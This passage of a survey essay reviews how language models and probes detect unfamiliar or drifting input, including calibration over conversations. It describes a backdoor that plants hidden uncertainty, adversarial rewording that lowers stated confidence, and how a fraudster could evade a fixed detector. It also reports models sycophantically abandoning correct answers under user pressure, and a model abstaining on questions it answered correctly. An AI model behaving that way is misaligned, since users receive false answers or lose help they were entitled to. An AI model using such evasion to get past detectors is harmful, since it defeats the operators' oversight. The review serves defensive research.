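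If the bank's customers have changed for good, a detector with a fixed reference will flag them for as long as it runs, even if the chatbot answers them well. The bank also can't tell from the alarm when the change began. *A Survey on Concept Drift in Process Mining* (2021) explains that gradual drift is harder to detect than sudden drift because it has no single starting point.

A language model's weights do not change during use, so its training data remain a fixed reference. However, the model predicts each token from everything earlier in the conversation, so a strange style becomes more predictable the longer it continues. A detector that relies on perplexity therefore judges new text partly against the earlier conversation, and it might never give a high score if the style changes slowly enough.

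### Typing errors in measured doses

To test gradual change, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, used typing errors to create a scale from familiar to unfamiliar input. They trained a small, 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that GPT-4 wrote and that should contain no typing errors. The model read one character at a time, so a misspelling could not change how the text split into tokens, a change that causes trouble with many glitch tokens.

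The researchers then misspelt a chosen share of the words in new stories, making one error per word by swapping two neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with one from a nearby key, or changing the capitals. They also trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's hidden states for clean stories and counted how many different features became active during a story. At layer 6 of 8, the count rose almost in a straight line with the share of misspelt words. When every word had an error, the count was nearly 30% higher than for clean text.

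Suresh and colleagues call the extra features spurious concepts, meaning that the model infers things that the text does not contain. The count alone does not establish this, because an autoencoder trained only on clean text would not be expected to learn a feature for misspellings and may have to reconstruct an unusual hidden state from many unrelated features. Under either explanation, the count grows steadily with the dose, as a detector of gradual change requires.

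To turn this into a score for each input, they defined an *energy score* for a hidden state $h$:

$$F(h) = \frac{\lVert h - Dz \rVert^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

The first term is the autoencoder's error when it rebuilds $h$ from its features, divided by $s$, the median error on the training text. The second term sums each feature's activity $z_i$, weighted by the feature's rarity, where $p_i$ is the share of training examples that activate it. A feature active on 1% of examples has a weight of log 99, or about 4.6. A feature active on 10% has a weight of 2.2, one active on half has a weight of zero, and more common features have negative weights. An input can therefore score highly because no combination of features fits its hidden states well, because they activate rare features strongly, or both.

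Clean stories had an average energy of 527.9, and the same stories with half their words misspelt had 568.7. Style also affected the score, with modern poetry averaging 558.0 and Shakespeare 600.4. By this measure, Shakespeare is further from the training stories than the misspelt stories are. Fine-tuning the model on high-energy misspelt stories reduced its later prediction loss by over 3% more than fine-tuning it on the lowest-energy ones, which supports the idea that the score measures what the model has yet to learn.

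They compared the energy score with two older measures at telling misspelt stories from clean ones:

| Measure | AUROC, 20% of words misspelt | AUROC, 80% of words misspelt |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

When 80% of words were misspelt, a threshold two standard deviations above the clean average caught 99.8% of the misspelt stories and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the clean ones. Suresh and colleagues don't report these rates for stories with 20% of words misspelt. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, which roughly fits the results at 80%, the same threshold would catch only about 23% of those stories, and a threshold of three standard deviations would catch about 4%.

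The score also rose in Llama 3.1 8B, from 771.8 for clean stories to 858.9 with 80% of words misspelt, but scores for the clean and misspelt stories overlapped more than in the small model. Suresh and colleagues attribute this to Llama's much broader training data, which makes typing errors less unusual for the model.

### What a few errors cost

Accuracy can fall even when only a few words are misspelt. Suresh and colleagues added typing errors to the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With 5% of words misspelt, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0%, and that of GPT-4o mini from 82.1% to 74.9%. GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model, fell from 91.26% to 86.45%, although it appeared to notice the errors in most of its reasoning traces.

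Noticing the errors therefore did not fully protect the reasoning model from them. But the test required it to choose an answer and gave no credit for pointing out a misspelling, so a warning could not improve its score. A user who received the warning could have corrected the question.

The size of these losses may partly reflect memorisation. If the models had memorised some MMLU questions, one altered word could disrupt their recall. GPT-4o mini lost 7.3 percentage points when 5% of words were misspelt, but only another 6.1 when the share rose to 75%. The loss should grow more evenly if typing errors simply made questions harder to read. On MMLU-CF, a version designed to exclude questions that models have trained on, Llama lost only 7.4 points with 75% of words misspelt, less than half its loss on the original test with 5%.

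The researchers also tried to use the internal signal to recover the lost accuracy. They trained Llama on passages containing speech-recognition errors, to bring its feature activity closer to its activity on the clean versions. Its accuracy on questions about the faulty transcripts rose from 49.5% to 58.3%. However, its accuracy on the clean passages also rose, from 60.0% to 67.9%, so the gap shrank only from 10.5 points to 9.6. Most of the gain evidently had little to do with the transcription errors.

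### What models say as the input gets worse

The clearest measurements of what models report as input gradually shifts come from models that answer questions about images. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) degraded 100 photographs of food in six ways, each at three levels of severity, and asked two small open models to pick the dish from four options and state their confidence.

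Darkness did by far the most damage. Across three increasing levels of darkness, the accuracy of one of the two models, Qwen2-VL-2B, fell from 99% to 92% to 22%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. Its average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in every condition. The probability it gave its own answer was more useful in mild darkness, where it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of at least 0.92. In the darkest photographs, the AUROC fell to 0.62, and the average probability had dropped by less than 6 points while accuracy had dropped by 77. The other model rarely stated a usable confidence.

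Larger models have shown a similar gap. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) corrupts more and more of the information that comes with a question. Gemini 2.5's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 70.5%, while its confidence, calculated from token probabilities, fell only from 99.7% to 98.5%. *Know What You do Not Know* (2025) tested three commercial models on five levels of image corruption. According to Ferdous's summary, the models were overconfident throughout, and they were better calibrated where they declined to answer more often.

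But a model's confidence in its answer doesn't show whether it recognises the input as unfamiliar. It could recognise that a photograph is unusually dark and still be sure that it shows a pizza. A search found no studies that ask models whether an input is unfamiliar at several points along a graded shift. The reasoning traces of GPT-5-thinking-nano come close, but Suresh and colleagues do not report how often the traces mentioned errors at each dose. Brzezinka's follow-up study used real names at ten levels of popularity, but the models whose answers it recorded never declined, so there was no point at which they began to flag obscure names.

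The misspelt stories would suit such an experiment. An experimenter could vary the share of misspelt words in each story from none to all, ask a model whether anything about the story is unusual, and plot the share of "yes" answers beside accuracy and the energy score. The share of "yes" answers for stories with no misspellings would be the false-flag rate. The plot would show whether the model starts to flag the misspelt stories before its accuracy falls, which matters more to a user than whether it can recognise a page of gibberish.

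### Confidence over a conversation

In a conversation, each message and reply becomes part of the input for the next turn, so the input drifts even if the subject stays the same. Studies of conversations have so far measured whether a model's confidence remains accurate, but not whether the model recognises when the input has moved outside its training experience.

Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 a question and then requested elaboration four times without adding any information. The main hypothesis, registered before data collection, was that stated confidence would rise, but it did not rise significantly in any of the three models. Claude's confidence fell by 3.2 percentage points on average, GPT-5.2's rose by 0.7, and Gemini's hardly changed. Each model answered only 15 questions in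 these conversations, and Claude's fall came almost entirely from five open-ended ones.

Harshavardhan also measured the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and concluded that long conversations disrupt calibration. For GPT-5.2, the error at the five turns was 0.36, 0.20, 0.48, 0.06 and 0.63. These swings are hard to interpret with 15 questions, and a control experiment casts further doubt on them. When Gemini answered the same questions in separate conversations, its error fell from 0.327 the first time to 0.005 the second. Gemini had no memory of the earlier conversation, so it cannot have improved. The drop more likely comes from how the study sampled or scored the answers.

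Pressure from the user has a clearer effect. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, calculated the calibration error separately for each turn $T$. They sorted the answers at that turn into groups by confidence, with $n_{Tk}$ of the $N_T$ answers in group $k$:

$$\text{ECE@}T = \sum_k \frac{n_{Tk}}{N_T}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_{Tk} - \text{confidence}_{Tk}\bigr|$$

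Confidence here is the average probability of the answer's tokens. On three sets of factual questions, the error of Llama 3.1 8B rose by 10 to 20 percentage points from the first turn to the second. But the message at the second turn tried to persuade the model to change its answer, so this was an abrupt shift rather than a gradual drift. In almost a quarter of the conversations where confidence rose, the model had switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

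MTCal, the proposed remedy, is a small network that estimates the model's confidence from its hidden states. It is trained to predict how often answers with similar confidence are right at that turn, rather than whether a single answer is right. On TriviaQA questions, this cut the error in Llama's confidence at the second turn from 26.4% to 2.3%. The average squared difference between confidence and correctness improved much less, from 22.2% to 20.0% over all turns. That measure also depends on how well the method separates right answers from wrong ones, so MTCal seems to correct the overall level of confidence more than it helps to identify wrong answers.

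What a probe measures can also change during a conversation. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's first answers to predict whether they were right, then kept the probe unchanged while the user replied. On the 81 questions that the model got wrong both at first and when asked to answer again, the probe's score rose by 0.38. It also rose, by 0.64, when the user supplied the right answer and the model adopted it. In this model, the score followed the answer that the model kept, whether or not it was true.

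Some of that rise could come from testing the probe on the questions that had trained it. On questions left out of the training, the rise for answers that stayed wrong was still 0.32. Llama 3 8B showed a smaller rise, but the effect did not hold up in the other four models. Tran also compared the probe with other signals before and after the user suggested a wrong answer. The figures are AUROCs for separating Qwen2.5-7B's right answers from its wrong ones:

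| Signal | First answer | After a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalised confidence | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Average token probability | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Probe from the first turn | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Probability given to "my answer is true" | 0.85 | 0.86 |

A test on first answers alone would have ranked verbalised confidence last and the other three about equal. After one more message, two of those three were worse than verbalised confidence. When offered a chance to abstain, the model declined 94% of the questions it had twice answered wrongly, but also 62% of those it had twice answered correctly.

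### Do probes survive a change of style or subject?

The best evidence on how probes handle a change of style comes from probes for truth. Truth differs from familiarity, since a popular misconception is false but very familiar. These experiments can therefore show ways a familiarity probe might fail, but not how often it would.

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) made true and false statements less and less like ordinary text by adding typing errors and stray punctuation, and by rearranging sentences into the inverted word order of Yoda, the *Star Wars* character. They used perplexity to estimate how far each version was from the training data, and checked this estimate against OLMo's open training data. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes separated simple true statements from false ones with an AUROC of at least 0.96, but the AUROC fell as perplexity rose. The probability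 that the model itself assigned to a statement being true became less reliable even faster.

The researchers trained new probes on each altered version, so a mismatch between old probes and new text cannot fully explain the decline. The hidden states seemed to separate true from false less clearly. Translation into French and Spanish had a stronger effect than the other changes but hardly raised perplexity. Monitoring perplexity would therefore not have revealed that the truth probe was getting worse. Errors in the machine translation may explain part of the decline.

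A probe that predicts whether answers are correct held up better in *Unsure but Certain* (2026). The paper studied a diffusion language model, which refines a whole passage instead of adding one token at a time. The probe was trained on maths problems with a moderate level of transposition errors. Without retraining, it scored 0.77, 0.75 and 0.74 at a third, two-thirds and twice that level, while the model's own confidence scored 0.61 to 0.67. The probe also worked with other kinds of error, but not on a different task. Changing the task seems to have hurt it more than changing the amount of noise.

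*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) found a milder loss with a new programming language. A probe that predicted whether Qwen3-Coder had judged a program correctly scored 0.67, down from 0.76 but still slightly above the model's confidence at 0.64.

When a probe fails to transfer, the model may still contain the information the probe was meant to detect. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained truth probes on Llama 3.3 70B for five subjects, such as logic, ethics and facts within fiction. Each probe worked well on the other four subjects, but the probes scored about 0.55, close to chance, when the model gave up its own answer to agree with a user. A single probe trained on all the situations worked well on every one, so the failure came from the narrow training examples.

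Ying and colleagues could predict almost perfectly how well a probe would transfer to a new subject. They compared its direction with that of a probe trained on the new subject, giving more weight to directions in which the hidden states vary most. Training the second probe requires labelled examples of the new subject, which limits the method's practical use.

A probe can score near zero even when the model still has the information. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) used a game in which the prompt states a secret 0 or 1, and the model must tell the truth to an ally and the opposite to a rival. After Gemma 2 9B learned this, a truth probe trained only on conversations with allies scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals. With allies, the true number and the required answer are always the same, so the probe could have learned to detect either. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation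 scored 1.000. It had about twice as many training examples and may only have detected a copy of the number in the prompt, but the number was clearly still available.

Retraining a probe for each new situation can also mislead. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B 14 versions of the instructions and, for each version, trained a new probe on the ally conversations. These probes scored from 0.08 to 1.00 on the rival conversations, as if some wordings had reversed the model's representation of the truth. But a single probe, left unchanged, scored at least 0.875 on all 14 versions.

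The same ambiguity could make familiarity probes fail, since a probe trained on odd-looking invented names may have learned to detect odd spelling. The wording of the question already affected some of Brzezinka's probes when they were applied to people instead of cities. No one appears to have tested familiarity probes on text whose style changes gradually.

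## Does flagging survive deliberate manipulation?

People can deliberately choose their words to change what a model flags. Some may want to cause false flags, so that the model becomes less confident about familiar material and perhaps refuses an ordinary question. Others may want to cause missed flags, so that it answers confidently about something absent from its training. For example, a fraudster might want a bank's chatbot to confirm an invented mortgage scheme. Evidence about one kind of manipulation is weak evidence about the other, because most models are already very confident, which leaves plenty of room to lower their confidence and little need to raise it.

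### Making a model doubt what it knows

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, made small changes to prompts, such as swapping in synonyms or adding typing errors, that were meant to lower the confidence the model stated without changing the prompt's meaning. The questions came from three sets: one on medicine, one that invites common misconceptions, and one of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. The main tests used Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5, which newer models have since replaced.

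Obadinma and Zhu asked for confidence in four ways. These are GPT-3.5's results on the misconception questions, before and after typing errors selected to lower its confidence:

| What the model had to give | Confidence before | Confidence after | Right answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer and a confidence | 94.4% | 93.4% | 33.3% |
| Reasoning, then an answer and a confidence | 90.3% | 87.2% | 34.5% |
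| A confidence for each step, then an overall one | 69.1% | 55.9% | 33.3% |
| Several reasoned answers, with their average confidence | 93.5% | 90.0% | 22.7% |

Only the step-by-step confidence fell much. That method also had the largest fall in any of these tests, about 30 percentage points, with GPT-3.5 on the yes-or-no questions. The average falls across all the tests were much smaller, at 6 points for synonyms and 8 for a mixture of word changes. In a smaller test on Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o, the average falls were 4 to 7 points.

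The last column of the table is more worrying for users. In the first row, confidence fell on only 13% of the questions, but at least a third of the answers changed, so at least a fifth of all the answers must have changed with no loss of confidence. A right answer that changes becomes a wrong one, so an attempt to cause doubt also produced confident mistakes. Liang et al., in *SECA*, sought wrong answers directly and found that rewording a question without changing its meaning can make both open and commercial models answer it wrongly.

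Obadinma and Zhu also removed the words of each question one at a time, starting with the most important. The answers changed more and more often, but average confidence stayed within 15% of its original level even when most of the question was gone. A question with most of its words missing is very unlike normal input, so a useful confidence score would have dropped sharply. Verbalised confidence in these models therefore seems to depend only weakly on the question, though it changed a lot when the prompt told the model to be more or less confident.

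The defences mostly failed when Obadinma and Zhu tested them on Llama 3 8B against attacks that added text to the operator's instructions. Paraphrasing the prompt changed the model's stated confidence on 34% to 92% of untampered prompts, and randomly changing the prompt did so on 72% to 100%. An operator could not distinguish these shifts from the effects of an attack. A perplexity filter usually let most of the tampered prompts through.

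All of these attacks tried to lower confidence. Obadinma and Zhu say that attacks could also raise it, but would have less room to do so. Their results do not show that anyone can suppress a model's warning about an unfamiliar name.

*Uncertainty is Fragile* (2024) also tested the first aim, using a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour planted in the model. When a question contained a certain trigger, the model became much less certain of its multiple-choice answer but still gave the same one. Chatbot users don't have the access needed to plant a backdoor, so the risk is mainly to companies that use models from untrusted sources.

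### Hiding an invention among familiar things

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) tested the second aim in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*. They gave six models 300 ordinary patient cases, each with one made-up laboratory test, physical sign or condition added. One of the made-up tests was called "serum neurostatin", according to HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info*. This is harder than answering whether serum neurostatin exists, because the model has to detect the made-up name while working on something else.

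Depending on the model, 50% to 82% of the responses elaborated on the invented detail. A prompt written to reduce such errors lowered the average from 66% to 44% and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%. Removing randomness from the models' output made no significant difference.

GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o without such a prompt and improved far more with one. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs without the prompt and 7.67% with it. GPT-5 apparently has enough information to reject most of these details but often does not use it unless prompted. Alternatively, the prompt may make it reject unfamiliar details whether or not they are real. Inserting real but rare laboratory tests as well would help distinguish these explanations, because a model that rejected details indiscriminately would reject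 those too.

Many external detectors would probably also miss an invented detail of this kind. If "serum neurostatin" takes up 4 tokens in a 200-token case, it contributes only 2% of the average hidden state, and the rest comes from ordinary medical writing.

An invented thing can also become familiar to a model. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that researchers published material about a made-up condition called bixonimania, and chatbots then described it as real. According to Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, several popular chatbots might have suggested it to a person whose eyes felt sore after too much screen time. Once a model has trained on such material, even a perfectly accurate familiarity signal would mark the name as familiar. If the chatbot uses web search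 instead, it finds the material and so doesn't get the warning that an empty result would give. In either case, the chatbot has to judge whether the source is credible, and recognising the name does not help with that.

### Nonsense questions and false premises

Models fabricate more when asked about an invented thing as if it exists than when asked whether it exists. A false premise can have the same effect even when every word in the question is familiar. In *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025), a GPT model rejected 84% of the false premises, while a Llama model accepted 50% of them and a Mistral model accepted 92%. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) cites an earlier study of health questions, in which models agreed with false claims more often when the question presupposed them more strongly.

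Arena, which compares AI models, has published results for newer ones on BullshitBench, a set of 100 questions that combine real technical terms into nonsense. Three models judged whether each response clearly rejected the question, partly recognised the problem or accepted the nonsense. The rates of clear rejection ranged from 2% to 91%:

| Model | Clearly rejected the question |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
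| Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| Mistral Large | 2% |

Earlier Claude models did much worse than Sonnet 4.6 (Claude Opus 4.1 scored 43%), and Arena concludes that developers can train this ability. More reasoning did not reliably help, and it made results worse in several model families. Training in reasoning also made results worse on AbstentionBench.

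As with PhantomBench's invented concepts, a model that rejected every question would get a perfect score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first and was also one of the three judges. The judges agreed with one another about 80% of the time, but the gap between 91% and 2% is too large for their disagreements to explain.

### Users who insist

Pressure during a conversation can raise or lower a model's confidence. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, studied Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview. The models became more confident in an answer because they had already chosen it, which made them less likely to change it. They also gave opposing advice far more weight than supporting advice, in a way that does not fit rational updating on evidence. A user who contradicts a model may therefore lower its confidence in a correct answer,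 and a model may become more confident in a mistake if nobody challenges it.

Some models often abandon correct answers under pressure. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models*, a review, describes EchoBench, in which users insist on wrong answers to questions about medical images. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed a correct answer in 46% of these trials and GPT-4.1 in 59%. Users who presented themselves as senior physicians had the strongest effect. Specialised medical models such as LLaVA-Med exceeded 95%, partly because they had trouble following instructions. These figures measure how often models changed their answers, not how confident they were, but the user still gets a false answer in place of a true one.

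Users who object to a model's answer usually also propose another one. Tran separated the effect of the disagreement from the effect of the proposed answer. For short factual answers, the proposed answer accounted for almost all of the effect. "I think it was Lyon" would therefore be much more likely to change a model's answer than "I think you're wrong".

If models learn to give way because training rewards agreement, that training might also damage their calibration. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained a model to agree with users. The model's expected calibration error grew by only 0.006, which could easily be chance (p = 0.38), so the result is little evidence of the collapse in the paper's title.

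### Why a detector becomes a target

The wrong suggestions in Tran's experiments made a probe much less accurate, although nobody had designed them to mislead it. Somebody who can send messages to a detector and see how it responds has a further advantage. Suppose that the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar messages, and a fraudster sends 20 versions of the same one. If each version has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is

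$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

The detector still catches 95% of messages, but the fraudster needs only one to get through. Real versions of a message are not independent. If all 20 share the feature that gives the message away, the detector may catch every one. But the fraudster can also learn from each response, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. If the detector never changes, the fraudster has unlimited time to learn, and any version that gets through once will get through again.

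The same reasoning explains why success on accidental oddities, such as ordinary typos, does not carry over to chosen ones. If something moves a hidden state by a distance $r$, the effect on the score of a linear probe with weights $w$ depends on the direction of the move. In $d$ dimensions,

$$\text{typical change, random direction} = \frac{r\lVert w\rVert}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \text{largest possible change} = r\lVert w\rVert$$

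With 4,096 dimensions, the largest change in the probe's score is 64 times the typical one. A person trying to change the score will aim for the direction that matters to the probe, which an accidental change would match only by chance. The gap is smaller in practice because people can change only the words of a message, and there may be no wording that moves the hidden state in exactly the worst direction.

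Obadinma and Zhu measured this kind of gap in the confidence that models state. When they added randomly chosen words about uncertainty to the operator's instructions, Llama 3 8B's average confidence fell by 0.3 percentage points. Words selected for their effect lowered it by 10.3 points. For GPT-3.5 the falls were 0.8 and 1.6 points, so selecting the words does not always make much difference. Still, a detector that catches nearly every heavily misspelt story could do far worse on text that someone has written to get past it.

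Researchers have begun to test attacks on confidence scores themselves. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) alters images in ways that leave a model's answer unchanged, and compares seven confidence scores before and after. An operator who checked only the answers would not notice the manipulation. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) looks for prompts that make a model unsure when it is right and sure when it is wrong. A fully successful prompt would push the AUROC below 0.5. Both papers concern confidence in answers, but nobody appears to have tested whether a choice of wording can stop a familiarity probe from detecting an invented name.

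*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) notes that well-calibrated confidence scores can strengthen safety mechanisms but may also give attackers more to exploit. A bank can keep its detector's scores private, limit repeated attempts and retrain the detector from time to time. However, a customer whose message the chatbot refuses can usually tell that something flagged it.
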